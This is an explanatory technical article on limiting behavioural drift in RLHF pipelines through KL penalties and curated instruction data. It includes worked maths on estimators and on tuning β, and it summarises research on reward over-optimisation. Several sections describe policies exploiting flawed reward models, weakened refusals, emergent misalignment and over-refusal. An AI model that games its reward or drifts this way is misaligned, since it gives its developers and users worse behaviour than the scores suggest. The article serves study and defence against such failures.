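# KL regularisation and curated instruction data as safeguards against drift in RLHF pipelines

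## What drifts during fine-tuning, and the two ways to limit it

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that can already produce text. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and others later use it to specialise that assistant in one task, such as solving mathematics problems. Every round adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. All of the model's skills and habits depend on the same weights, so training one behaviour often changes others too. Drift is any change in behaviour that the people running the training did not intend.

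Practitioners limit drift in two main ways. They penalise the model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a trusted earlier version, and they mix curated instruction data (selected examples of wanted behaviour) into the training.

### From raw text to a specialised assistant

The first stage, pretraining, trains a model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and then Italy.

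Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to reproduce good answers to a set of prompts, so that it responds to questions. The amount of data varies widely. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the pattern for later recipes, used on the order of 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other language models.

Developers next train a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model, to give any answer to a prompt a single score. It learns from comparisons in which people mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts. Many problems arise because the score only approximates human approval and is fitted to a limited sample of it.

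The next stage, reinforcement learning, uses the SFT model, the reward model and a set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) without example answers. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it produces the assistant that the public uses. A newer variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a final answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Tülu 3's training ended with a small RLVR run on about 10,000 prompts.

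Real pipelines have since become longer, and the model can drift in each added round. The developers of DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made RLVR famous, ran RLVR until the scores levelled off, returned to SFT on about 800,000 samples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that mixed verifiable rewards with reward models. By 2026, as Lambert describes, several laboratories were training separate specialist models for different skills and then training a single model to imitate them all; Kimi K3 had nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten.

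Training also continues after release, when task-specific fine-tuning turns a finished assistant into a specialist using data for one job. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four open assistants of between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming. They measured 15 kinds of behaviour before and after, including refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence). The training data had nothing to do with most of these behaviours, but many of them still changed.

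### Four kinds of drift

Unintended changes take several forms, and four of them recur in the literature:

- Reward over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls, as when a policy begins to repeat itself, switches languages or, in one of Lambert's examples, writes readable mathematical reasoning that arrives at a wildly wrong answer.
- Forgotten skills are abilities that an earlier stage taught and a later one erodes: after SFT on mathematics problems, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B scored 11.8 percentage points lower on a test of following explicit instructions about format and content, as Elcock and colleagues found.
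- Weakened refusals mean that the model complies with harmful requests it used to turn down: when Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school arithmetic, the share of its answers to harmful requests that a safety classifier flagged rose from 9.4% to 11.2%.
- Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of flawed examples, such as the insecure computer code in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), where the damage spread well beyond programming.

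Over-optimisation requires a reward to exploit, so it occurs only in reinforcement learning. The other kinds of drift can result from SFT alone. Stopping training early is probably a weak remedy, because Qwen2.5-3B had already lost 7.4 of its 11.8 points when Elcock and colleagues took their first measurement.

Drift can also make a model safer. The rise in the Llama example is small, and the same arithmetic training took Qwen-3-4B, which started out rather unsafe, from 27.0% of answers flagged to 8.5%. Elcock and colleagues found that SFT moved their 60 combinations of model and measure by about 5 percentage points on average, with 28 going up and 30 going down, and they judged the harmful and beneficial changes to be about equal. A safeguard that only stops a model from changing will therefore block some improvements along with the damage. How much that matters depends on how well the safeguard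 can tell harmful changes from beneficial ones.

### Limiting how far the model moves

A KL penalty needs a number for how far the policy has moved from a reference model, a frozen copy of the earlier model that the trainers trust. During RLHF that is usually the SFT model. During later task-specific fine-tuning it is the finished assistant. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of possible outputs $x$, the KL divergence is

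$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is a weighted sum over all possible outputs. Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability under $P$ to its probability under the other distribution, weighted by its probability under $P$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

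Suppose a model could answer with only two words, "No" and "Sure". To a certain prompt the reference model $Q$ answers "No" with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.1. After some training the policy $P$ gives each word 0.5. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

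KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. RLHF normally puts the policy first. This version grows quickly when the policy gives substantial probability to outputs that the reference model almost never produces. If the reference model had given "Sure" a probability of only 0.01, the divergence would be 1.61 nats with the policy first and 0.64 nats with the reference model first. The reference-first version is largest when the policy gives very little probability to outputs that are likely under the reference model.

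The penalty is this divergence multiplied by a coefficient, β. Trainers subtract it from the reward in reinforcement learning or add it to the loss in SFT. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model but leaves less room to increase the reward. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 include such a term. They include it because RLHF starts from a model that already has many abilities it could lose, whereas classical reinforcement learning starts from a random one.

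The KL penalty does not distinguish harmful changes from improvements. In the two-word model, if the prompt asks for help with a burglary, a fall in the probability of "No" from 0.9 to 0.5 weakens a refusal. If the prompt asks how to kill a frozen computer program, the same fall is an improvement, because the reference model was over-refusing, or refusing harmless requests. The KL divergence is 0.51 nats in both cases. Elcock and colleagues found this effect in real models when they added a KL penalty to SFT, which pulled behaviour back towards the starting point whether the original change had been for better or for worse.

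The KL penalty doesn't distinguish between kinds of change, which is also its main attraction. Developers don't have to list the behaviours they want to protect, so the penalty can limit changes that nobody thought to look for, at least when those changes shift the outputs enough.

### Showing the model what to keep

The other way to limit drift is to train on curated instruction data, which are prompts and answers chosen to show the wanted behaviour. They typically combine refusals of harmful requests with ordinary helpful replies, since training on refusals alone could teach a model to refuse everything. In SFT, trainers mix these examples with the task data. In reinforcement learning, where the task data contain no example answers, they can add a separate next-token loss, called the PTX loss, on the curated examples or on pretraining text.

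Curated instruction data can correct faults in the reference model as well as prevent new ones, because the examples are chosen to show good behaviour. Training on a refusal of the burglary request makes the policy more likely to refuse it, even if the reference model would have complied. A KL penalty can only pull the policy back towards the reference model, including its faults.

The weakness of curated instruction data is its limited coverage. Lambert describes SFT as training a model to predict the next token when the preceding text is close to examples it has seen. Training on a few hundred refusals about weapons may also lead the model to refuse requests about fraud, or the same weapons requests in another language, but the method doesn't guarantee it. Weakened refusals are comparatively easy to counter because developers know what a refusal looks like and can write one. Emergent misalignment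 is harder to counter because the harmful behaviour appears on subjects that nobody had connected with the training data.

Each measure therefore rests on an assumption that could be wrong. For KL regularisation, it is that limiting the model's distance from the reference model also limits harmful changes, without having to identify them. For curated instruction data, it is that good examples protect behaviour beyond their own wording. The experiments in the following sections test both assumptions.

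### How experiments measure unwanted behaviour

Researchers usually test refusals with a fixed list of harmful requests. HarmBench, one of the most common, has 400 of them. The model under test answers each request, and a second language model, the judge, classifies the answers. *DataShield* (2026) describes a typical protocol, in which GPT-4o scores each answer from 1 to 5. A score of 4 marks an explicit safety violation, and 5 marks complete fulfilment of the harmful request. The harmful rate is the percentage of answers that score 4 or 5. Careful researchers also run control tasks unrelated to safety, such as the general-knowledge exam MMLU, to check whether the training has damaged the model more widely.

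Those controls matter because a safety judge can misclassify a broken model as a dangerous one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions and found that some checkpoints responded to harmful requests with single letters. The safety classifier, Llama Guard, labelled many of those letters unsafe. The harmful response rate rose from 27.0% before training to 48.7% at the checkpoint with the best science score, but some of that increase may be because the model became less fluent, not less cautious.

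Even with fluent answers, the measured harmful rate can depend heavily on the judge's instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one judge model classify the same answers using 12 versions of its prompt, all with the same definition of harm. The harmful rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while the rate for GPT-4.1 moved by only 2.1 percentage points, so no standard correction could convert figures from one judge setup to another. Zhang had no human labels to show which wording was right.

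Changing the judge model adds more disagreement. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), pairs of judges agreed on between 63% and 88% of identical items. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compared two judges on 3,534 answers from medical chatbots. They agreed on 67%, and in nearly all the disagreements GPT-5.4-nano was the one that called the answer unsafe (1,147 answers, against 15 for Claude Sonnet 5). Agreement also depends on subject matter. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that six judges were fairly close on answers about violence, but on advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 differed from the others by marking most answers unsafe.

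A harmful rate of 10% in one paper and 20% in another may therefore describe the same behaviour. Comparisons are much more reliable within one experiment that uses the same requests, judge and judge prompt. For example, both medical judges' ratings showed that a change to the chatbots' instructions made the answers safer, though the reduction was 24.7 percentage points with one judge and 13.1 with the other.

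Some noise remains even then. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that results varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed. The choice of test requests can also determine whether a model appears more or less safe after fine-tuning. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on arithmetic scored as safer than before on SORRY-Bench, one list of harmful requests, but less safe on another list drawn from the BeaverTails collection.

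## How the KL penalty works in reinforcement learning

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning maximises only the average reward of the policy's responses, so the best policy always gives the top-scoring response to a prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They argue that even a perfect reward model would not prevent it, because any probability on a second-best answer lowers the average. The KL penalty changes what training maximises, and therefore which policy is best.

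### The objective and its optimum

Write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ for the reference model's probability, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. For each prompt, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ means the average over responses sampled from the policy. The divergence is itself an average over the same samples, so the two terms combine:

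$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution, in which the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + r/\beta = \ln \pi^* + \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

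$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. This policy is the reference model's distribution with every response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.70, a better answer with probability 0.29, and an exploit with probability 0.01. The exploit is a bad answer that the reward model wrongly scores highest. The rewards are 0, 1 and 4. At β = 1 the weights are 0.70 × 1, 0.29 × 2.72 and 0.01 × 54.6, or 0.70, 0.79 and 0.55. They add up to 2.03, so the exploit's share is 0.55/2.03, about 27%.

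| β | Ordinary answer | Better answer | Exploit | KL from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 34% | 39% | 27% | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 7% | 91% | 3.95 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.61 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 changes the result sharply because the reward is in an exponent. The exploit starts out 70 times less likely than the ordinary answer, so it needs a reward lead of β ln 70, or about 4.25β, to become equally likely. Its lead is 4, which is just short of the 4.25 needed at β = 1 but nearly twice the 2.12 needed at β = 0.5. The better answer becomes slightly more likely as β falls to 1, but by β = 0.5 it has lost almost all its probability to the exploit.

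The penalty therefore protects against exploits only to the extent that the reference model rarely produces them. Language models never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty on any response.

The formula depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A coefficient of 0.1 may therefore be strict in one paper and lax in another.

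### Early forms and the Bayesian reading

The objective is older than chat assistants. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used it to improve a network that composed melodies. They kept a frozen copy of the network trained on existing music and trained a second copy, the policy, with a reward for following rules of music theory and a penalty for diverging from the frozen copy. They also tried a simpler variant that added the frozen copy's log-probability to the reward but left out the policy's own. The optimal policy under that variant always makes the same choice, which in the three-response example at β = 1 would be the better answer. The variant lacks the full KL penalty's incentive to spread probability across responses, because that incentive comes from the policy's own log-probability.

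Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined the penalty with a reward model trained on human choices. They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. They used the penalty to keep the responses varied and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model was still valid. In the story task, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because people judged only the style of the continuations.

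Korbak and colleagues read the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior, a version of the reference model updated on what the reward favours. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof and traces the result to earlier work that treats control as inference. In practice, the Bayesian reading helps separate failures where the target distribution is wrong, as when it gives an exploit 91% probability, from failures where training doesn't reach the target.

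Real runs often fall short of the target. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimal reward in one experiment because they used a known reward function on a small model. After two million sampled continuations, the policy's reward was still well below the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. The table above therefore shows where training is heading, and a short run may end before the exploit dominates the policy's outputs. The Bayesian interpretation doesn't determine how large β should be, and Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers little help with such settings.

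### One training step

In practice nobody computes $\pi^*$, because a prompt has far too many possible responses to list. The policy moves towards it through repeated small updates, each of which follows the same sequence:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in the batch, one token at a time.
2. The reward model gives each finished response a single score.
3. The policy and the reference model both process the finished text once, without generating anything new. This yields the log-probability that each model gives to each token, and the trainer subtracts the reference model's figure from the policy's.
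4. The trainer multiplies these differences by β and subtracts them from the reward.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with an above-average penalised reward become more likely and the rest less likely.

For example, a three-token response might receive a reward of 1.5. The policy gives the tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, and the reference model gives them 0.4, 0.8 and 0.05. The log-probability differences are 0.22, 0 and 1.79, which sum to 2.01. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.20 and the penalised reward is 1.30. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the third token, which is six times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

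The same arithmetic shows why training settles at $\pi^*$. At the β = 1 optimum of the three-response example, the log-probability differences are −0.71 for the ordinary answer, 0.29 for the better one and 3.29 for the exploit. Subtracting these from the rewards of 0, 1 and 4 gives 0.71 for each response. Once every response has the same penalised reward, moving probability between them cannot raise the average, and the updates cancel out.

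### Estimating the divergence from samples

The log-probability difference for one sampled response is an estimate of the KL divergence. It is right on average, but it varies a lot from sample to sample and can be negative, as it is for the ordinary answer above, although the true divergence never is. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) describes two less noisy alternatives, and practitioners call the three estimators k1, k2 and k3. Their formulas use the log-probability difference $u = \ln\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$. The table applies them to the three-response example at β = 1, where the true divergence is 0.75 nats.

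| Estimator | Formula | Average over the policy's responses | Standard deviation of one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $u$ | 0.75 | 1.60 |
| k2 | $u^2/2$ | 1.56 | 2.34 |
| k3 | $e^{-u} - 1 + u$ | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The k3 estimator adds $e^{-u} - 1$ to k1. This term averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so the estimate stays unbiased. It also tends to be high when $u$ is low, which cancels some of the noise and keeps the estimate from being negative.

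The k2 estimator is biased, and in this example its average is twice the true value. It is much more accurate when the two models are close. If the policy has moved only to 0.65, 0.33 and 0.02, the true divergence is 0.0083 nats and k2 averages 0.0093. Tang and Munos (2025) found the same trade-off in simulations in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. With few samples k2 had a smaller error than k1, but with many samples its bias gave it a larger one.

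In *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) propose another way to reduce noise. A language model gives probabilities for every possible next token, not only the one it sampled, so their estimator can replace part of the sampling with exact averages.

### Why the penalty's place in the code matters

An accurate estimate of the divergence doesn't guarantee a correct update, because the update depends on the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. Programmers can put the penalty in two places. InstructGPT subtracts it from the reward, as in the steps above. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek R1, samples several responses to each prompt, compares their rewards, and adds the KL estimate directly to the loss.

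The two placements differ because the KL divergence depends on the weights in two ways. Changing the weights changes the log-probability difference for a given response, and it also changes which responses the policy produces. For any estimator $k$ of the divergence, the full gradient has a term for each:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla k\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[k\,\nabla \ln \pi(y|x)\big]$$

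Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the first term, because the software that computes gradients treats the sampled responses as fixed. Putting it in the reward gives only the second term.

With k1, the first term is the average change in log-probability over the policy's own samples. This average is zero because probabilities sum to one, so raising one response's probability lowers others. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty. When k1 is in the reward, the second term is the whole gradient and the penalty works as intended.

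k2 gives the right gradient when used in the loss, although its value is wrong. Its derivative is $u\,\nabla\ln\pi$, the same gradient that k1 produces in the reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same results for all three estimators.

The k3 estimator is popular in the loss, but Tang and Munos show that its gradient there is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence with the reference model first, instead of the intended $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. They also give the policy that results from this penalty, $\pi(y) = \beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example at β = 1, this policy gives the exploit a probability of 73%, compared with 27% under the intended penalty. At β = 2 the probabilities are 46% and 6%, but at β = 0.5 the exploit is less likely under the k3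 penalty (86%) than under the intended one (91%).

The reference-first divergence mainly penalises taking probability away from the common answers and barely penalises raising the probability of a response that starts at 1%. A practitioner who increases β to suppress a rare exploit therefore gets much less protection from k3 in the loss than the textbook formula would provide.

In a response of many tokens, an early token influences every later position, including how far the policy will diverge there. A loss that adds up separate token-level penalties leaves out this influence. Tang and Munos recommend penalising each token for the log-probability differences from its own position to the end of the response.

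In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics using the KL estimators k1 and k3. They tested each estimator in the reward and in the loss, with β values from 0.05 to 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or wholly at every β. With k1 in the loss, both models became unstable at some settings.

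The two remaining combinations trained stably, and k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. The size of the gain is uncertain because the comparison covers two models and one training task, but its direction agrees with the theory. Adding the estimate to both the reward and the loss also restores the correct gradient.

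k3 may not be as stable in other kinds of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports severe gradient spikes with k3 in the loss and steady training with k2. Its experiments used diffusion models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right, and applied the estimator to whole sequences. The exponential in k3 can become enormous when $u$ covers a whole sequence, which probably explains the difference.

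All of these results assume that the responses come from the current policy. Large training runs are often asynchronous, so older copies of the policy generate responses while the newest copy is learning. In this setting, none of Shah and colleagues' four combinations gives an unbiased gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that k2 also becomes biased, though generally less than the other two.

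An imperfect penalty can still help. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic puzzle, using responses up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilised it with a β of only 0.005.

### The penalty is separate from PPO's limit on each update

Many RLHF pipelines use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has its own limit on how fast the policy may change. PPO compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch of responses and removes the incentive to push any response's probability much further than a set ratio in one update. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this as a step-wise form of KL regularisation. PPO's limit is easy to confuse with the KL penalty because both restrain the policy and involve a ratio of probabilities.

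PPO limits how far each update moves the policy, but its comparison point moves along with the policy. If each update could raise an exploit's probability by at most a fifth of its current value, that probability could still climb from 1% to more than 91% in 25 updates. The KL penalty always measures from the same reference model, so it keeps growing as the policy moves away. Jaques and colleagues made the same distinction in 2016 between their frozen prior and earlier methods that penalised distance from the previous iteration. Ziegler and colleagues used both restraints together, running PPO on the penalised reward.

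### Choosing the reference model and β

Where the reward doesn't favour one response over another, the optimal policy follows the reference model, so the choice of reference determines which behaviour the penalty preserves. The reference is usually the SFT model, but Lambert mentions that it can also be an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint. Reasoning experiments sometimes start from a model with less training. Shah and colleagues measured KL divergence from the initial model in every run, which for Qwen was a base model. A penalty towards a base model protects its fluency and knowledge, but it can't preserve refusals that the base model never learned.

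Some trainers reset the reference during a run by replacing it with the current policy. This lets learning continue after the penalty has stalled it, and Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap with penalty-free training.

Resetting the reference to the current policy weakens the KL constraint, as the formula for $\pi^*$ shows. If a run reaches its optimum at β = 1, resets, and reaches its optimum again, each response's probability has been multiplied by $e^{r}$ twice, before normalisation. This gives the same policy as a single run at β = 0.5. In the example, one reset raises the exploit's probability from 27% to 91%, and further resets push it towards 100%. *EMA Policy Gradient* proposes a gentler option, a reference that trails the policy as a moving average of its weights. With either method, the penalty no longer measures distance from the original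 fixed reference.

For β itself, the simplest approach is a constant. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, with a reward model scaled so that its scores on the original model's outputs had mean 0 and variance 1. They found, however, that runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. For the story tasks they set a target divergence instead and adjusted β after each batch:

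$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

The penalty coefficient β rises if the policy has moved further than the target and falls if it has moved less. Clipping limits each change in β to 2%. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones.

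How tight a KL limit is depends on the length of the response, because the divergence adds up over tokens. Ten nats over a 24-token continuation is about 0.4 nats per token, whereas ten nats over a 1,000-token answer is 0.01 nats per token, which is a very tight limit.

An adaptive β controls how far the model moves from the original, but it doesn't determine whether that distance is acceptable. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) reports trying starting coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4, letting the controller adjust them, and discarding any run that ended more than 20 nats from the original model, because the researchers had found that larger distances went with repetitive exploitation of the reward. They chose that cut-off by watching the outputs, so another task would need its own.

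### β in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model and without sampling from the policy. It still contains the KL penalty, in the form of β. Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z$$

The term with $Z$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out when two answers are compared. The policy's own log-probability differences can then stand in for the reward. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the DPO loss is

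$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers the first answer.

Suppose people prefer the first of two answers nine times out of ten. The reward gap between them must then be ln 9, about 2.2. To fit that preference, the policy has to change the relative log-probability of the two answers by 4.4 nats at β = 0.5 and by 22 nats at β = 0.1. A smaller β therefore allows more drift, as it does in reinforcement learning.

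DPO's restraint is weaker in one respect, because its loss is computed only on the answers in the training pairs and doesn't measure the divergence on what the policy would now write. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Lambert describes a common remedy, an extra term that keeps the preferred answer likely in absolute terms.

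Standard DPO applies the same β to every pair. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han et al., 2025) adjusts β for each pair separately and reports better results on general chatbot benchmarks than DPO or other ways of relaxing the penalty.

### Recipes that drop the penalty

Developers of reasoning models disagree about whether to include the penalty. DeepSeek R1 was trained with GRPO and its KL term. DAPO, an open 2025 recipe for reasoning models, omits the term (Hu, 2025, *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods*). Its developers argue that a model learning to reason at length must move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. Open-Reasoner-Zero, another open recipe from that year, also omits the KL term, and its developers reported rising scores and longer responses.

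The case for dropping the KL penalty is stronger in RLVR than in RLHF. One of Ziegler and colleagues' reasons for the penalty was to keep the policy where the reward model's scores were still reliable. An automatic check of a final answer doesn't lose accuracy as the policy changes, although a policy can still exploit a badly written check. Removing the penalty also saves memory and computation, because training no longer requires keeping a second model in memory and running it on every response. The penalty can also reduce performance. In Shah and colleagues' stable runs on mathematics, lower values of β gave higher scores.

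Some researchers drop the KL penalty even with a learned reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) corrects the reward for the reward model's possible errors. It uses the KL divergence only to measure drift, and the amount of drift determines how cautious the correction should be.

These results mostly concern whether the model improves at the trained task. Beyond mathematics, Shah and colleagues tested only college physics, chemistry and biology, so developers can infer little about refusals or truthfulness from a finding that a lower β helps. An automatic check for correct answers rewards neither, and without a KL penalty nothing in the objective preserves them.

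## How far the KL penalty prevents exploitation of the reward

Developers use the KL penalty partly to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. Testing whether it does requires knowing the true quality of the policy's responses throughout training, but human ratings are too expensive to collect on that scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a second reward model in place of human judges.

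### Over-optimisation with a stand-in for human judges

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the score of a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called the gold model, as the truth. The paper used the gold model to label pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. It then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and scored the policy's responses with both models. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

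They optimised the policy using reinforcement learning with PPO and, separately, best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. The KL divergence of this method is exactly $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 responses moves the output distribution about 5.9 nats.

The gold scores followed simple curves in the square root of the KL divergence. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$, the fitted forms were

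$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. In reinforcement learning the gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and is back to zero when $d$ is $e$ times larger. A run that reaches about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak has therefore lost everything it gained. For best-of-n sampling the factor is 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They doubt that the reinforcement-learning curve holds close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

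Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the policy could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More training data for the proxy also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A six-billion-parameter policy started with a better gold score than a smaller one and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

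Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy slows the growth of the gold score because some responses score highly by chance. If the noise has the same variance as true quality, only about half of any gain in proxy score reflects better quality. But well-behaved noise can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better within the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps doing so long after extra length stops helping.

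### Early stopping by another name

These runs used no KL penalty. In separate runs, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient β. They found that the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same whatever the value of β. A larger β made the score level off sooner, as stopping the run early would have done.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The formula for the optimal policy suggests that this happens because the penalised optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence from the reference model. Training with the penalty therefore pushes the policy to gain more proxy reward per nat of divergence, and some of that reward comes from the proxy's errors.

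Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They mostly used default PPO settings, and PPO already limits each update, which slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. They could not explain why this indirect restraint led to less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

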